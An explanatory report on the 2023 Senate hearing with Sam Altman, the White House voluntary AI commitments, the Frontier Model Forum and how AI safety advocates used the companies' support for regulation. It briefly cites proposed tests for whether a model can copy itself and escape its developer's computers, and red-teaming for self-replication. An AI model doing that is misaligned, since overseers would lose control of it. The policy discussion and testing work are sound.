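# AI safety advocates and the AI companies' calls for regulation in 2023

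## What the AI companies asked for and promised in 2023

In 2023 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies asked governments to regulate their industry. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a United States Senate subcommittee in May that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. In July seven companies made safety promises at the White House, and four of them then founded an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. Many people who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe welcomed these steps and cited them to support their own proposals. Some of the companies later fought binding safety laws, and people have since disagreed about whether it was a mistake to rely on the companies' support.

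The term "frontier AI companies" covers the firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2023 the main ones were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the model GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. The term also includes Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Meta, the owner of Facebook.

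AI safety advocates are people and organisations outside the AI companies who press for policy to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, for example, published an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. An advocate relies on the companies if the advocate's case or plan would weaken if the companies withdrew their support. An advocate can agree with a company or quote its chief executive without relying on it in this sense.

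Under licensing, a developer needs a government permit to build or release certain models, and the government can withdraw that permit. Voluntary commitments are public promises that companies make to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Binding rules are legal duties that a regulator or court can enforce. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the industry it covers, or that industry's largest firms, instead of the public. Licensing raises suspicion of capture because an incumbent, a firm already established in the market, can often afford compliance costs that a newcomer cannot.

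### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing, the first of a planned series. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The official record, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), lists three witnesses, all of whom testified under oath: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the methods behind current AI.

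Senators of both parties at the hearing regretted how little Congress had done about social media, and several said they did not want to be late again. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large corporations coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them."

Altman's opening statement was more tentative than that. He said the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capabilities. He became firmer under questioning. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which companies need a licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman answered. He said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about an agency to oversee its work. When Graham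 suggested that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by revoking its licence, Altman agreed that it clearly should.

In that exchange the ideas were Graham's and Altman assented to them. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, then asked something more open. He wanted two or three specific reforms from each witness, in plain English, as if they were "queen or king for a day." Altman gave him three:

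1. A new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, could take the licence away, and would ensure compliance with safety standards.
2. A set of safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
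3. Audits by independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, who would say whether a model met the stated thresholds.

These proposals form one scheme in which the tests set a standard, outside auditors check whether a model meets it, and the agency can withdraw permission if it does not. Marcus, who had complained a little earlier that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us," proposed a similar scheme, with a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and a monitoring agency with the power to recall products. His third proposal was funding for safety research. The head of OpenAI and one of the industry's best-known critics thus largely agreed on the broad shape of a regulator.

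It was harder to decide which models the regulator would cover. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any law would need a definition and asked Altman to attempt one. Altman said the easiest way would be to cover every model above a threshold of compute, the amount of computation used to train it. He warned that the threshold would have to change, and might have to come down as researchers found more efficient algorithms, since a later model could then reach the same abilities with less computation. He preferred a capability threshold, though he thought it harder to do. Under that rule, a model that can do certain listed things would need a licence, however much computation went into it.

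Ossoff asked which abilities. Altman wanted to send a considered answer later, but when pressed he named two: helping to create novel biological agents, and persuading or manipulating people or influencing what they do or believe.

That second example fits poorly with what he had told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, shortly before. She had said she could not imagine a licensing scheme that would regulate so vast a technology. Altman replied that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today." He meant it for when artificial general intelligence was approaching, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and he said this might take a long time. Yet he had also told Hawley that models' power to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election a year away, and Marcus had cited early research in which opinionated language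 models changed their users' views. A strict persuasion test might have covered GPT-4, whereas the licensing Altman described to Hirono would have covered no product that OpenAI then sold.

For current models, Altman supported labels on AI-generated images, published test results with independent checks, and a right for users to keep their data out of training. He was vaguer about liability. He told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection of Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from suits over what their users post. But when Graham asked whether a person harmed by the tool could sue the company, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise. When Hawley proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, Altman first asked whether people could not sue already, then said that clearer laws on the technology and on consumer protection would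 definitely be a good thing.

Altman also wanted to limit the burden on smaller developers. He told Ossoff that a new law should not hold back startups, individual researchers or open-source models. (These are more precisely called open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them.) When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the risks of a new agency, Altman said it might slow American industry so much that China or another country moved ahead. He said it might also impose burdens that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he said, and on Google and the few others in the lead. He added that small developers would still have to comply with some requirements, because a smaller model can also do great harm. Marcus and Hawley both brought up regulatory capture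 at the hearing, Marcus directly after this answer.

Altman disagreed with the advocates about the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter had asked for. He told Hawley that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 and had no plans to start within six months, but he thought the letter framed the issue wrongly. He cared about audits, safety standards and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails, and he could not see what would happen after the six months ended. Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and would rather hold back mass deployment than research.

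Altman's proposals had a clear structure but very few details. He gave no figure for a compute threshold and only one example of a test. He offered to send Kennedy the details and the names of people who could run the agency, which he did not want to run himself. Blumenthal warned that the details would be decisive. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

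Blumenthal also said that many industries come to Congress "all in favor of rules, but not those rules," and then turn out to dislike every rule, but he sensed genuine willingness in the room that day. Marcus, sitting next to Altman, vouched for Altman's sincerity about his fears. Neither judgement could be tested yet, since there was no bill for a company to accept or refuse.

### The written testimony

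Altman's prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), is weaker than his answers to Graham and Kennedy. He called regulation of AI "essential" and said it was vital that companies test their models internally and externally before release and publish the results. To ensure this, he wrote, the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" above a crucial threshold of capabilities, alongside incentives for full compliance.

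Registration is a weaker requirement than licensing, because a developer only has to tell the government what it is doing and can carry on without waiting for permission that might be refused. In his recommendations to government, Altman suggested that it bring together a broad range of experts and organisations to write and update the safety standards, and that countries look into forms of international oversight. He did not mention a new agency or the power to revoke a licence in those recommendations.

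The written statement is probably the better guide to what OpenAI as an organisation was ready to ask for, because a company's lawyers and policy staff usually review such statements closely. Altman's answer to Kennedy is good evidence of a different kind, since he raised the licensing agency himself and listed it first. People who later said that OpenAI had asked for a licensing agency were right about the testimony under oath, but the written statement contained only a request to consider licensing or something milder.

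OpenAI went further on international oversight that same spring. In a blog post quoted by Competition Policy International in *Google and OpenAI Disagree on Government Oversight of AI*, the company wrote that any effort above a certain threshold of capability or compute would need to answer to an international authority. That authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and limit how widely developers could deploy their models. At the hearing, Altman had pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and conceded that the idea sounded naive.

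### IBM, Microsoft and Google

IBM disagreed with OpenAI at the same hearing. Montgomery asked Congress for what she called precision regulation, which means regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The law would define which uses carry the greatest risk to people and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and for high-risk uses they would also have to assess the effects and show how the system performed in tests for bias. OpenAI's proposal would regulate whoever trains a very powerful model, while IBM's would largely regulate whoever uses AI in hiring, lending or an election.

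Graham asked Montgomery whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology. "I don't think so," she said. Asked whether developers should need a licence, she said "potentially, yes" for some tools. She told Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and that she did not want to slow down action on present risks while Congress built something new. Coons replied that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they would need, and she agreed. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, later asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble monitoring agency, she said, "Oh, absolutely." Without endorsing a licensing body, she then encouraged Congress to make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI and to understand emerging risks.

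Hirono raised the main difficulty with IBM's approach. The same tool that writes a joke can write material for election fraud, so a general-purpose model is hard to classify by its use. That is a reason to regulate the model itself, and OpenAI and Microsoft based their position on it.

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft endorsed Altman's call for licensing and supported a new regulator to run it. Its policy paper, *Governing AI* (2023), which had a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith, went into far more detail than Altman had. Microsoft divided the technology into layers and proposed different law for each. It thought existing law would mostly be enough for applications, the products that people use. For example, a bank that may not discriminate in its lending may not do so with AI either. Microsoft wanted new rules and licences for the most capable models. It also wanted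 licences for the data centres where developers build and run those models, because the models need huge amounts of specialised computing, which gives a government a physical place to enforce its rules.

Microsoft also said that a licence holder would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, have internal and external experts test it extensively before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Much like Altman, the company called compute a workable but imperfect stand-in for capability, and proposed to start with a compute threshold and soon replace it with a capability threshold. It also shared his aim of covering a small number of frontier models and leaving alone the many models that already existed. Microsoft promised to share its specialised knowledge to help governments set the threshold, to help them define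 the licence requirements, and to support enforcement.

Two things suggest that the paper was serious. Microsoft ran the Iowa data centre where OpenAI had trained GPT-4, so it was asking for a licence requirement on its own business. It also wrote that society should not leave these matters to the "good judgment and self-restraint" of developers alone. But Microsoft's support for licensing was not independent of OpenAI's, since it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sold access to OpenAI's models.

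Three days after the hearing, Google set out a different position in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023). Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, wrote that AI was "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well." He asked for common standards and "proportional, risk-based regulation," and suggested that leading companies form a global forum on AI. He did not propose a licence or a new regulator, and he dismissed calls to halt development as unlikely to work.

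In a June filing to the US Department of Commerce, Google openly opposed a "Department of AI" and supported a "hub-and-spoke approach" instead. The hub would be a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, and the spokes would be the regulators that already oversee finance, health care and other fields. Google argued that AI raises different issues in each industry, and that regulators with experience of an industry would handle them better than a new agency issuing rules from above. Newsio reprinted that passage in *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023).

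This argument about expertise is respectable and close to IBM's. But as the Washington Examiner noted in *A 'Department of AI'?*, NIST has no authority to enforce anything. Under Google's design, a bank regulator could act on a bank's use of AI, but nobody would decide whether a developer may train or release a general-purpose model. Advocates worried about catastrophe wanted a regulator mainly to make that decision.

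OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and IBM all favoured regulation, but their requests conflicted. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for a licensing agency, while Google and IBM asked for rules that existing agencies could apply. The common remark that the AI industry had asked for regulation did not distinguish between these requests.

### The White House commitments

The administration of President Joe Biden was meanwhile after something it could get without Congress. In May 2023 the President and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies agreed to a set of commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*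 (2023), contains eight promises. The companies undertook to:

1. Red-team new models, with independent experts among the testers, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. The testers were to pay significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias.
2. Share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and set up or join a forum for common safety standards.
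3. Guard the weights of unreleased models (the trained parameters) against hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for instance through bounties or contests.
5. Develop watermarks or similar means by which people can tell that a sound recording, image or video came from an AI system.
6. Publish a report on every significant new model release, covering its capabilities, its limits, the safety tests and the effects on society.
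7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. Develop and deploy advanced AI to help with great problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

A second group of eight companies signed in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. IBM had spoken against a new agency in May but signed these voluntary commitments.

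The third and fourth promises describe ordinary good practice for a software company with valuable secrets. The eighth is a promise to build more AI. Safety advocates were most interested in the first, second and sixth, which cover testing models, sharing the results and publishing them. But where the text mentions particular models, the promises apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of that time, which included GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. A company could therefore release a new model no better than GPT-4 without a red-team exercise or a report and still keep its promises. The shorter fact sheet for the public left this limit out and referred only to the companies' "AI systems."

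The testing and reporting promises also apply only to major public releases, so they would not cover a powerful new model that a company used only internally. The companies could also leave out of their reports any results about dangerous capabilities that they judged it irresponsible to disclose.

The commitments were weaker than what Altman had asked for in his answer to Kennedy. He had asked for tests that a model must pass. The signatories promised to run tests, but nothing in the text obliges a company to hold a model back if the results are bad. He had also asked for auditors independent of the company, but under the commitments each company designs its own testing regime and picks the outside experts. The commitments don't create the agency he wanted, which could revoke licences. They provide for no official to inspect the work, no deadline for most of it, and no penalty. The law firm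 Jones Day called the commitments non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree To White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), and no party to them claimed otherwise.

The White House described the companies' voluntary commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. The administration was preparing an executive order and said it would seek bipartisan legislation. The companies said they meant the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. They did not promise to support any such regulation, or to refrain from lobbying against it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulations (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration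 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). His view was common at the time among people who wanted more.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Within a week, four of the companies acted on the second White House promise, to establish or join a forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023). Walker had suggested a forum of leading companies in May. Amazon, Inflection and Meta had also signed the White House commitments but were not founders.

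The joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, lists four aims for the body: advancing research on AI safety, including standard tests of what models can do; identifying best practices for developing and releasing frontier models; sharing knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies; and supporting uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The fourth aim uses nearly the same words as the eighth White House promise. For the first year, the founders planned to concentrate on best practices, safety research and secure channels for sharing information about risks, beginning with a public library of tests for frontier models. They also planned an advisory board, a charter and an executive board.

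Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a "strong commitment" to their safety and are willing to take part in joint work. These criteria are too vague to hold a member to. The founders set no minimum standard of testing and described no procedure for checking on members or expelling them. Their definition of a frontier model is also vague. It covers models that exceed the capabilities "currently present in the most advanced existing models," which, taken literally, excludes every existing model. They probably meant the next generation, as in the White House text.

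Outsiders were unsure what kind of body the Forum was. In the *Fortune* article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) described it as a trade organisation set up to craft regulations and policies, and possibly "the first true A.I. lobby." The founders wrote about research, standards and support for work that governments already had under way. They neither mentioned lobbying for or against laws nor ruled it out. The Forum could not ask for a licensing agency on behalf of all its members, because two of the four wanted one and a third had just told the Commerce Department that it did not.

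The Forum's most tangible early result was the AI Safety Fund, which its founders and several philanthropic donors announced in October 2023. The fund had more than $10 million to pay independent researchers for work such as better tests of dangerous capabilities. This was a real contribution to a small field, though a minor expense for companies of this size. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024.

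In August 2024, fifteen months after Altman testified before the Senate, OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed binding safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

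## How safety advocates used the companies' statements

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 could weaken the advocates' case only to the extent that the case had depended on OpenAI's support. In the 2023 documents, many advocates agreed with the companies and several quoted them, but fewer relied on them to make their argument. People who think the advocates made a mistake that year often assume that their case depended heavily on OpenAI's support.

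An advocate agrees with a company when both want the same thing, each for their own reasons. Marcus and Altman both asked the Senate for an agency with real power over AI products, and Marcus could have kept asking even if Altman had changed his mind. Citing a company is a closer connection, because the advocate presents its words as evidence, for instance that the danger is real or that a proposed rule is workable. If the company later changes its position, that evidence may become weaker, but the advocate can still quote its earlier statements.

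Reliance means that the case or plan itself needs the company's support. The plainest example would be a plan with voluntary commitments as its only protection, which would fail as soon as the companies stopped keeping them. One piece of work can involve more than one degree. A paper may base its argument on evidence that has nothing to do with any company's wishes and still need company names on its title page to get people to consider it.

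### The signatures on the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman's testimony, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it.

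The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave these signatures a prominent place. The first sentence of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Altman and Hassabis, after the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Its list of notable signatories starts with "CEOs of top AI labs", followed by the people who wrote the standard textbooks and the Turing Award winners. CAIS also noted in that list that Meta's leaders had not signed, and it did so "pointedly," according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). CAIS used the signatures as evidence that the people building the technology took the danger seriously, and probably also to embarrass Meta, which would not say so.

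A chief executive's warning that his industry's products might lead to human extinction carries some weight, because most businesses would rather keep such a risk quiet and nobody can put the warning down to an outsider's ignorance. But a sceptic may suspect the executive of wanting to make the product sound powerful, or of wanting rules that rivals cannot afford. CAIS could answer the sceptic by pointing to its other signatories, who included Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Fortune also highlighted the Harvard constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. McKibben told the magazine that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such problem in time.

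News coverage gave the companies more prominence than CAIS had. CAIS headed its release "Top AI Scientists Warn" and described a coalition of scholars from many disciplines. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* opened with industry leaders who feared the technology they were building, though it also reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, from the Australian broadcaster ABC, reported that CAIS had released the statement after "convincing major industry players to come out publicly." CAIS had evidently sought the companies out, and their names brought it a good deal of attention.

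CAIS cited the companies but did not rely on them. The statement contained no request for any particular law, and CAIS did not present the signatures as a promise to support one. Without the three chief executives, the statement would have received less news coverage, but its claim and the scientists' support for it would have been the same. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 did not contradict Altman's signature, since a company can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still oppose a given bill.

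### The authors of the frontier regulation paper

Five weeks after the one-sentence statement, company staff helped publish a white paper, which took far more effort than signing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that governments should regulate the most capable general-purpose models. Eight of the 24 authors worked at AI companies: four at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The others came mostly from universities, research institutes and a law firm.

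Company staff probably did a larger share of the work than their number among the authors suggests. Half of the six lead authors were company staff. A note on contributions lists three of those six as writers: Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, both of OpenAI. According to the same note, authorship did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by anyone's employer. OpenAI nonetheless posted the paper by Anderljung and colleagues among its own publications on 6 July.

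The argument for regulation depends little on what the companies wanted. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for it: dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and capabilities can spread quickly to people who ignore the safeguards. They concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement. The enforcement options they considered ranged from voluntary certification to fines and licences, though they thought licences were justified only for the activities with the highest risk.

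They did cite the Senate hearing in support of licensing, but only in a footnote, between a long quotation from Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation research institute, and two opinion polls that found 52 and 70 per cent support. They also warned that a regulator lacking expertise was more vulnerable to regulatory capture. The remedies they listed included independent experts and "cooling off" periods for officials who leave to work for the companies. They added that even an expert regulator's rules can strengthen incumbents, and that governments should design the rules to prevent this.

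The paper's plan depended on the companies more than its argument did. Developers would first try out safety practices with academics and civil society. Those practices could become standards and eventually legal requirements. Meanwhile, voluntary schemes would help build the skills and institutions that formal regulation requires. If developers stopped cooperating, they could slow this process, but governments could still pay for tests and auditors themselves, which the paper also recommended.

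The paper also relied on the companies for its standing, and two of its authors more or less acknowledged this when a critic pressed them. The critic called the proposals "unambitious" in a post, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI. The critic complained that the paper "halfheartedly suggests licensing," did not discuss when a developer should halt a training run, and toned down its authors' fear of extinction. Justin Bullock, one of the authors, accepted that the proposals were not ambitious. He replied that the goal had been to find next steps that a varied group from companies, universities and non-profits could agree on.

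Anderljung replied that he saw the paper's "primary value and goal" as bringing together a fairly broad coalition in favour of regulating frontier models. He conceded that writing with many co-authors often weakens recommendations, but he thought the trade-off worthwhile. He went further than the paper himself, saying he thought governments would need something like licensing or prior approval. He suggested that cloud providers might have to check that customers buying large amounts of computing power had the relevant licence.

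This is reliance in the strict sense, though limited. If a paper's main value lies in the breadth of its coalition, it loses value when companies that employ a third of the authors turn against binding rules. The authors had also already asked for less to gain that breadth. Neither Anderljung nor Bullock said that company employees had pressed for weaker language, and Anderljung attributed the weakness to the number of co-authors and the contentious subject.

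Anderljung also warned that loud calls for regulation from industry could be "counterproductive," because people may assume that the companies have ulterior motives. He seems to have wanted the companies to be part of the coalition without leading it. That was a hard position to hold in July 2023, when Altman's testimony was already the best-known call for licensing.

### Reactions to the Senate hearing

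Advocates who wrote about Altman's testimony online were mostly pleased with his proposals and uneasy about him. In *AI #12*, part of his weekly survey of AI news, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Altman had given the only clear and crisp answer when Kennedy asked for specific reforms. He wrote that it was also the strongest in content, "although not as strong as I'd like of course." Mowshowitz agreed with Altman because he already wanted strict rules and was measuring the answer against them. If Altman had given a weak answer, Mowshowitz would have had grounds to complain but no reason to change his position.

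A LessWrong user who watched the hearing posted the exchanges on catastrophic risk as *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*. One commenter singled out the proposal to test all the most advanced models for dangerous properties as the "absolutely key thing" and noted that nobody seemed to have objected. Another approved of tests for specific dangerous capabilities because people in policy could easily understand a threshold such as self-replication. Neither commenter argued that the policy was right because OpenAI wanted it.

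The unease was partly about Altman's candour. Blumenthal read out an old sentence in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. The user who posted the quotes remarked that Altman did not correct him and went on to talk about employment. Diziet (2023) similarly complained in *Brief notes on the Senate hearing on AI oversight* that when Marcus called on Altman to state his worst fears, Altman gave a "broad vague answer" that did not mention extinction. Diziet also noticed several allusions to earlier conversations between witnesses and members of Congress, and thought that substantial private lobbying was likely.

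Other readers disliked the influence OpenAI stood to gain. One commenter approved of bringing outside experts into government but thought it "kinda sucks" that OpenAI would get to recommend people to run the new agency, "as a reward for defecting and being the first to accelerate." The commenter would have preferred that role to go to safety research groups that had committed not to speed up AI development.

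Some advocates also paid close attention to the exact wording of Altman's assurances. He had told the senators that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-4's successor within six months. When he confirmed in November that the company was working on GPT-5, a commenter pointed out that the six months still had three days left. Another replied that having no plans to do something is different from planning or committing not to do it.

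In July the same subcommittee heard Amodei together with Bengio and Russell. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, was meant to be a short list of quotes, but its writer was surprised by how much of the hearing dealt with existential risk, which includes human extinction. Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of them give priority to AI risk. Because Bengio and Russell ran no AI company, advocates no longer had to rely on a chief executive to show that Congress was hearing serious warnings.

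Some forum users who worried about catastrophe followed the issue closely and noticed within days that the companies' interests might differ from their own. They spoke for themselves, not for organisations, and a handful of posts cannot represent everyone who shared their worry.

### Reactions to the White House commitments and the Forum

The commitments of July 2023 were a harder test for advocates than the testimony, because the companies were offering promises in place of rules, at least for the time being. Scharre called the commitments a first step that had to lead to binding regulation, but he also found a "gaping hole" in them. According to the White House's summary, the companies agreed to release a model's weights only "when intended and when security risks are considered." As Scharre told CNAS, outsiders can easily strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights. Meta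 had published its Llama 2 models the week before, and an uncensored version of one of them was online within a day.

His colleague Tim Fist, who had co-written the frontier regulation paper, thought the promises deserved praise. He said the agreement was meaningful because the seven signatories included most of the organisations able to build a frontier model. He also asked for ways for companies to prove they had kept particular promises, since doing something on paper is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the risk. Michael Depp, a third member of the CNAS team, complained that the administration had so far produced mostly "nonbinding statements or voluntary frameworks" and said that going further would require Congress to act.

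All three approved of the commitments, but none treated the companies' word as enough. Calling the promises a first step still involves some reliance on the companies, because the public has only their good faith until a law arrives. An advocate who praises the promises is betting that they will make a law more likely. Ee and O'Brien (2023) acknowledged this risk in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, on GovAI's blog, writing that it remained to be seen whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation."

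Campaigners outside the AI safety world responded similarly. Common Dreams (2023), a progressive news site, reported that advocacy groups and experts applauded the administration and pressed Congress and federal regulators for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails." People who feared extinction were more divided in online discussions. Some called the commitments good news, while others objected that the companies had accepted no limit on how fast they could advance and had even promised, in the eighth commitment, to build more frontier systems.

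Advocates seem to have reacted less strongly to the Frontier Model Forum. Ee and O'Brien took its launch as evidence that some of the companies meant to keep their commitments, though they left open how the Forum would work with existing international bodies. They did not suggest that it could do a regulator's job.

### Advocates who distrusted the companies

Other advocates wanted a pause, which no frontier company had offered. The Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in its open letter of March. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) recounts that the letter drew over 30,000 signatures and heavy press coverage, along with strong criticism from many people who worked on AI policy. The letter came two months before the CAIS statement, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, so advocates could clearly get public attention without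 those companies' support.

The letter's signatories wrote that decisions about whether to build minds that might replace humans "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders," and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause quickly. Yet they also quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computation used for new models. The signatories agreed and wrote that "that point is now."

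The Institute plainly did not trust OpenAI. It used OpenAI's words as a standard that the company was failing to meet, and its argument would have been just as strong if OpenAI had disowned those words. An advocate can therefore quote a company extensively without depending on its goodwill.

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in the spring of 2023, went further. Its members wanted governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems. They held their first protest that May outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, the same month Microsoft published its licensing proposal. The group could not have been relying on the companies for its policy, since Altman and Walker had both rejected it, though its supporters may well have quoted the chief executives' warnings too.

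In October 2023, Conjecture, a London AI company whose leaders campaigned against the race to build artificial general intelligence, published an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. It accused other AI safety advocates of hiding their beliefs about the danger and asking only for what seemed politically feasible. Two people discussed the essay soon afterwards in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, where they summarized its accusation as "lots of people in AI Alignment are lying." According to one set of notes in that dialogue, the essay makes many good points, including that people who hold back their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest.

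The charge of lying is too strong for the frontier regulation paper. Anderljung, one of its lead authors, told his critic publicly that he favoured more intense versions of what he had signed. But Conjecture had identified a real problem with working in coalitions, because a legislator who read only the paper would have underestimated how strict he thought regulation needed to be.

### How widespread reliance was

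On this evidence, few safety advocates relied on the companies' statements in the strict sense in 2023. Reliance was strongest among the policy researchers who developed the case for frontier regulation with company staff, mainly those at GovAI and, to a lesser degree, those at CNAS, which had two affiliates among the paper's authors. Their reasons for regulation did not depend on the companies, but the breadth of their coalition and the early stages of their plan did. The plan was for voluntary practices to become law over time.

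The claim that "the AI safety movement" trusted the companies does not fit CAIS, at least in its use of the signatures. It also does not fit the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI or Conjecture, which were among the movement's most vocal members. In *Akash's Shortform*, a later forum comment, Akash lists CAIS with Conjecture and the Future of Life Institute among organisations that had openly criticised the AI laboratories.

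Public documents probably understate how much advocates relied on the companies. An advocate who privately told a senator's staff that the industry would accept a licensing bill would have relied heavily on the companies but left little trace. Funding and staff ties could also make an organisation dependent on the companies without its papers mentioning it. The GovAI and CNAS researchers matter out of proportion to their numbers because they wrote detailed proposals that officials could turn into rules, whereas the groups that distrusted the companies were mostly asking for a halt that no government was then preparing to impose.

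## The case for working with the companies

The policy researchers at GovAI and CNAS wanted a regulator with legal powers, and in 2023 they could seek one with the companies' help or campaign for it from outside. The case for working with the companies has four premises. Legislators listen when a manufacturer warns about its own product. The companies had the technical knowledge and the models that any rule would need. A small movement has to accept allies who share its policy goals, whatever their motives. And critics can hold a company to a promise it makes in public. Supporters mostly argued for these points separately, so presenting them as one case is partly a reconstruction.

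### Warnings from the makers

Courts often give extra weight to a statement against the speaker's interest. The legal comparison is this report's own, but CAIS used much the same reasoning when it publicised the chief executives' signatures.

Some senators' reactions in May 2023 fit this premise. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal told Altman he had invited him because Altman had been "very constructive in calling attention to the pitfalls" of AI. Durbin called the hearing historic and remarked that many senators had built their careers on the opposite message, that the economy thrives when government gets out of the way.

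Some suspect that OpenAI asked for licences because they would suit it. A defender can answer that a licence may well help an incumbent, but a chief executive who also warns senators that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world" is inviting restrictions and lawsuits. This is a fair answer, though talk of danger can also serve as advertising.

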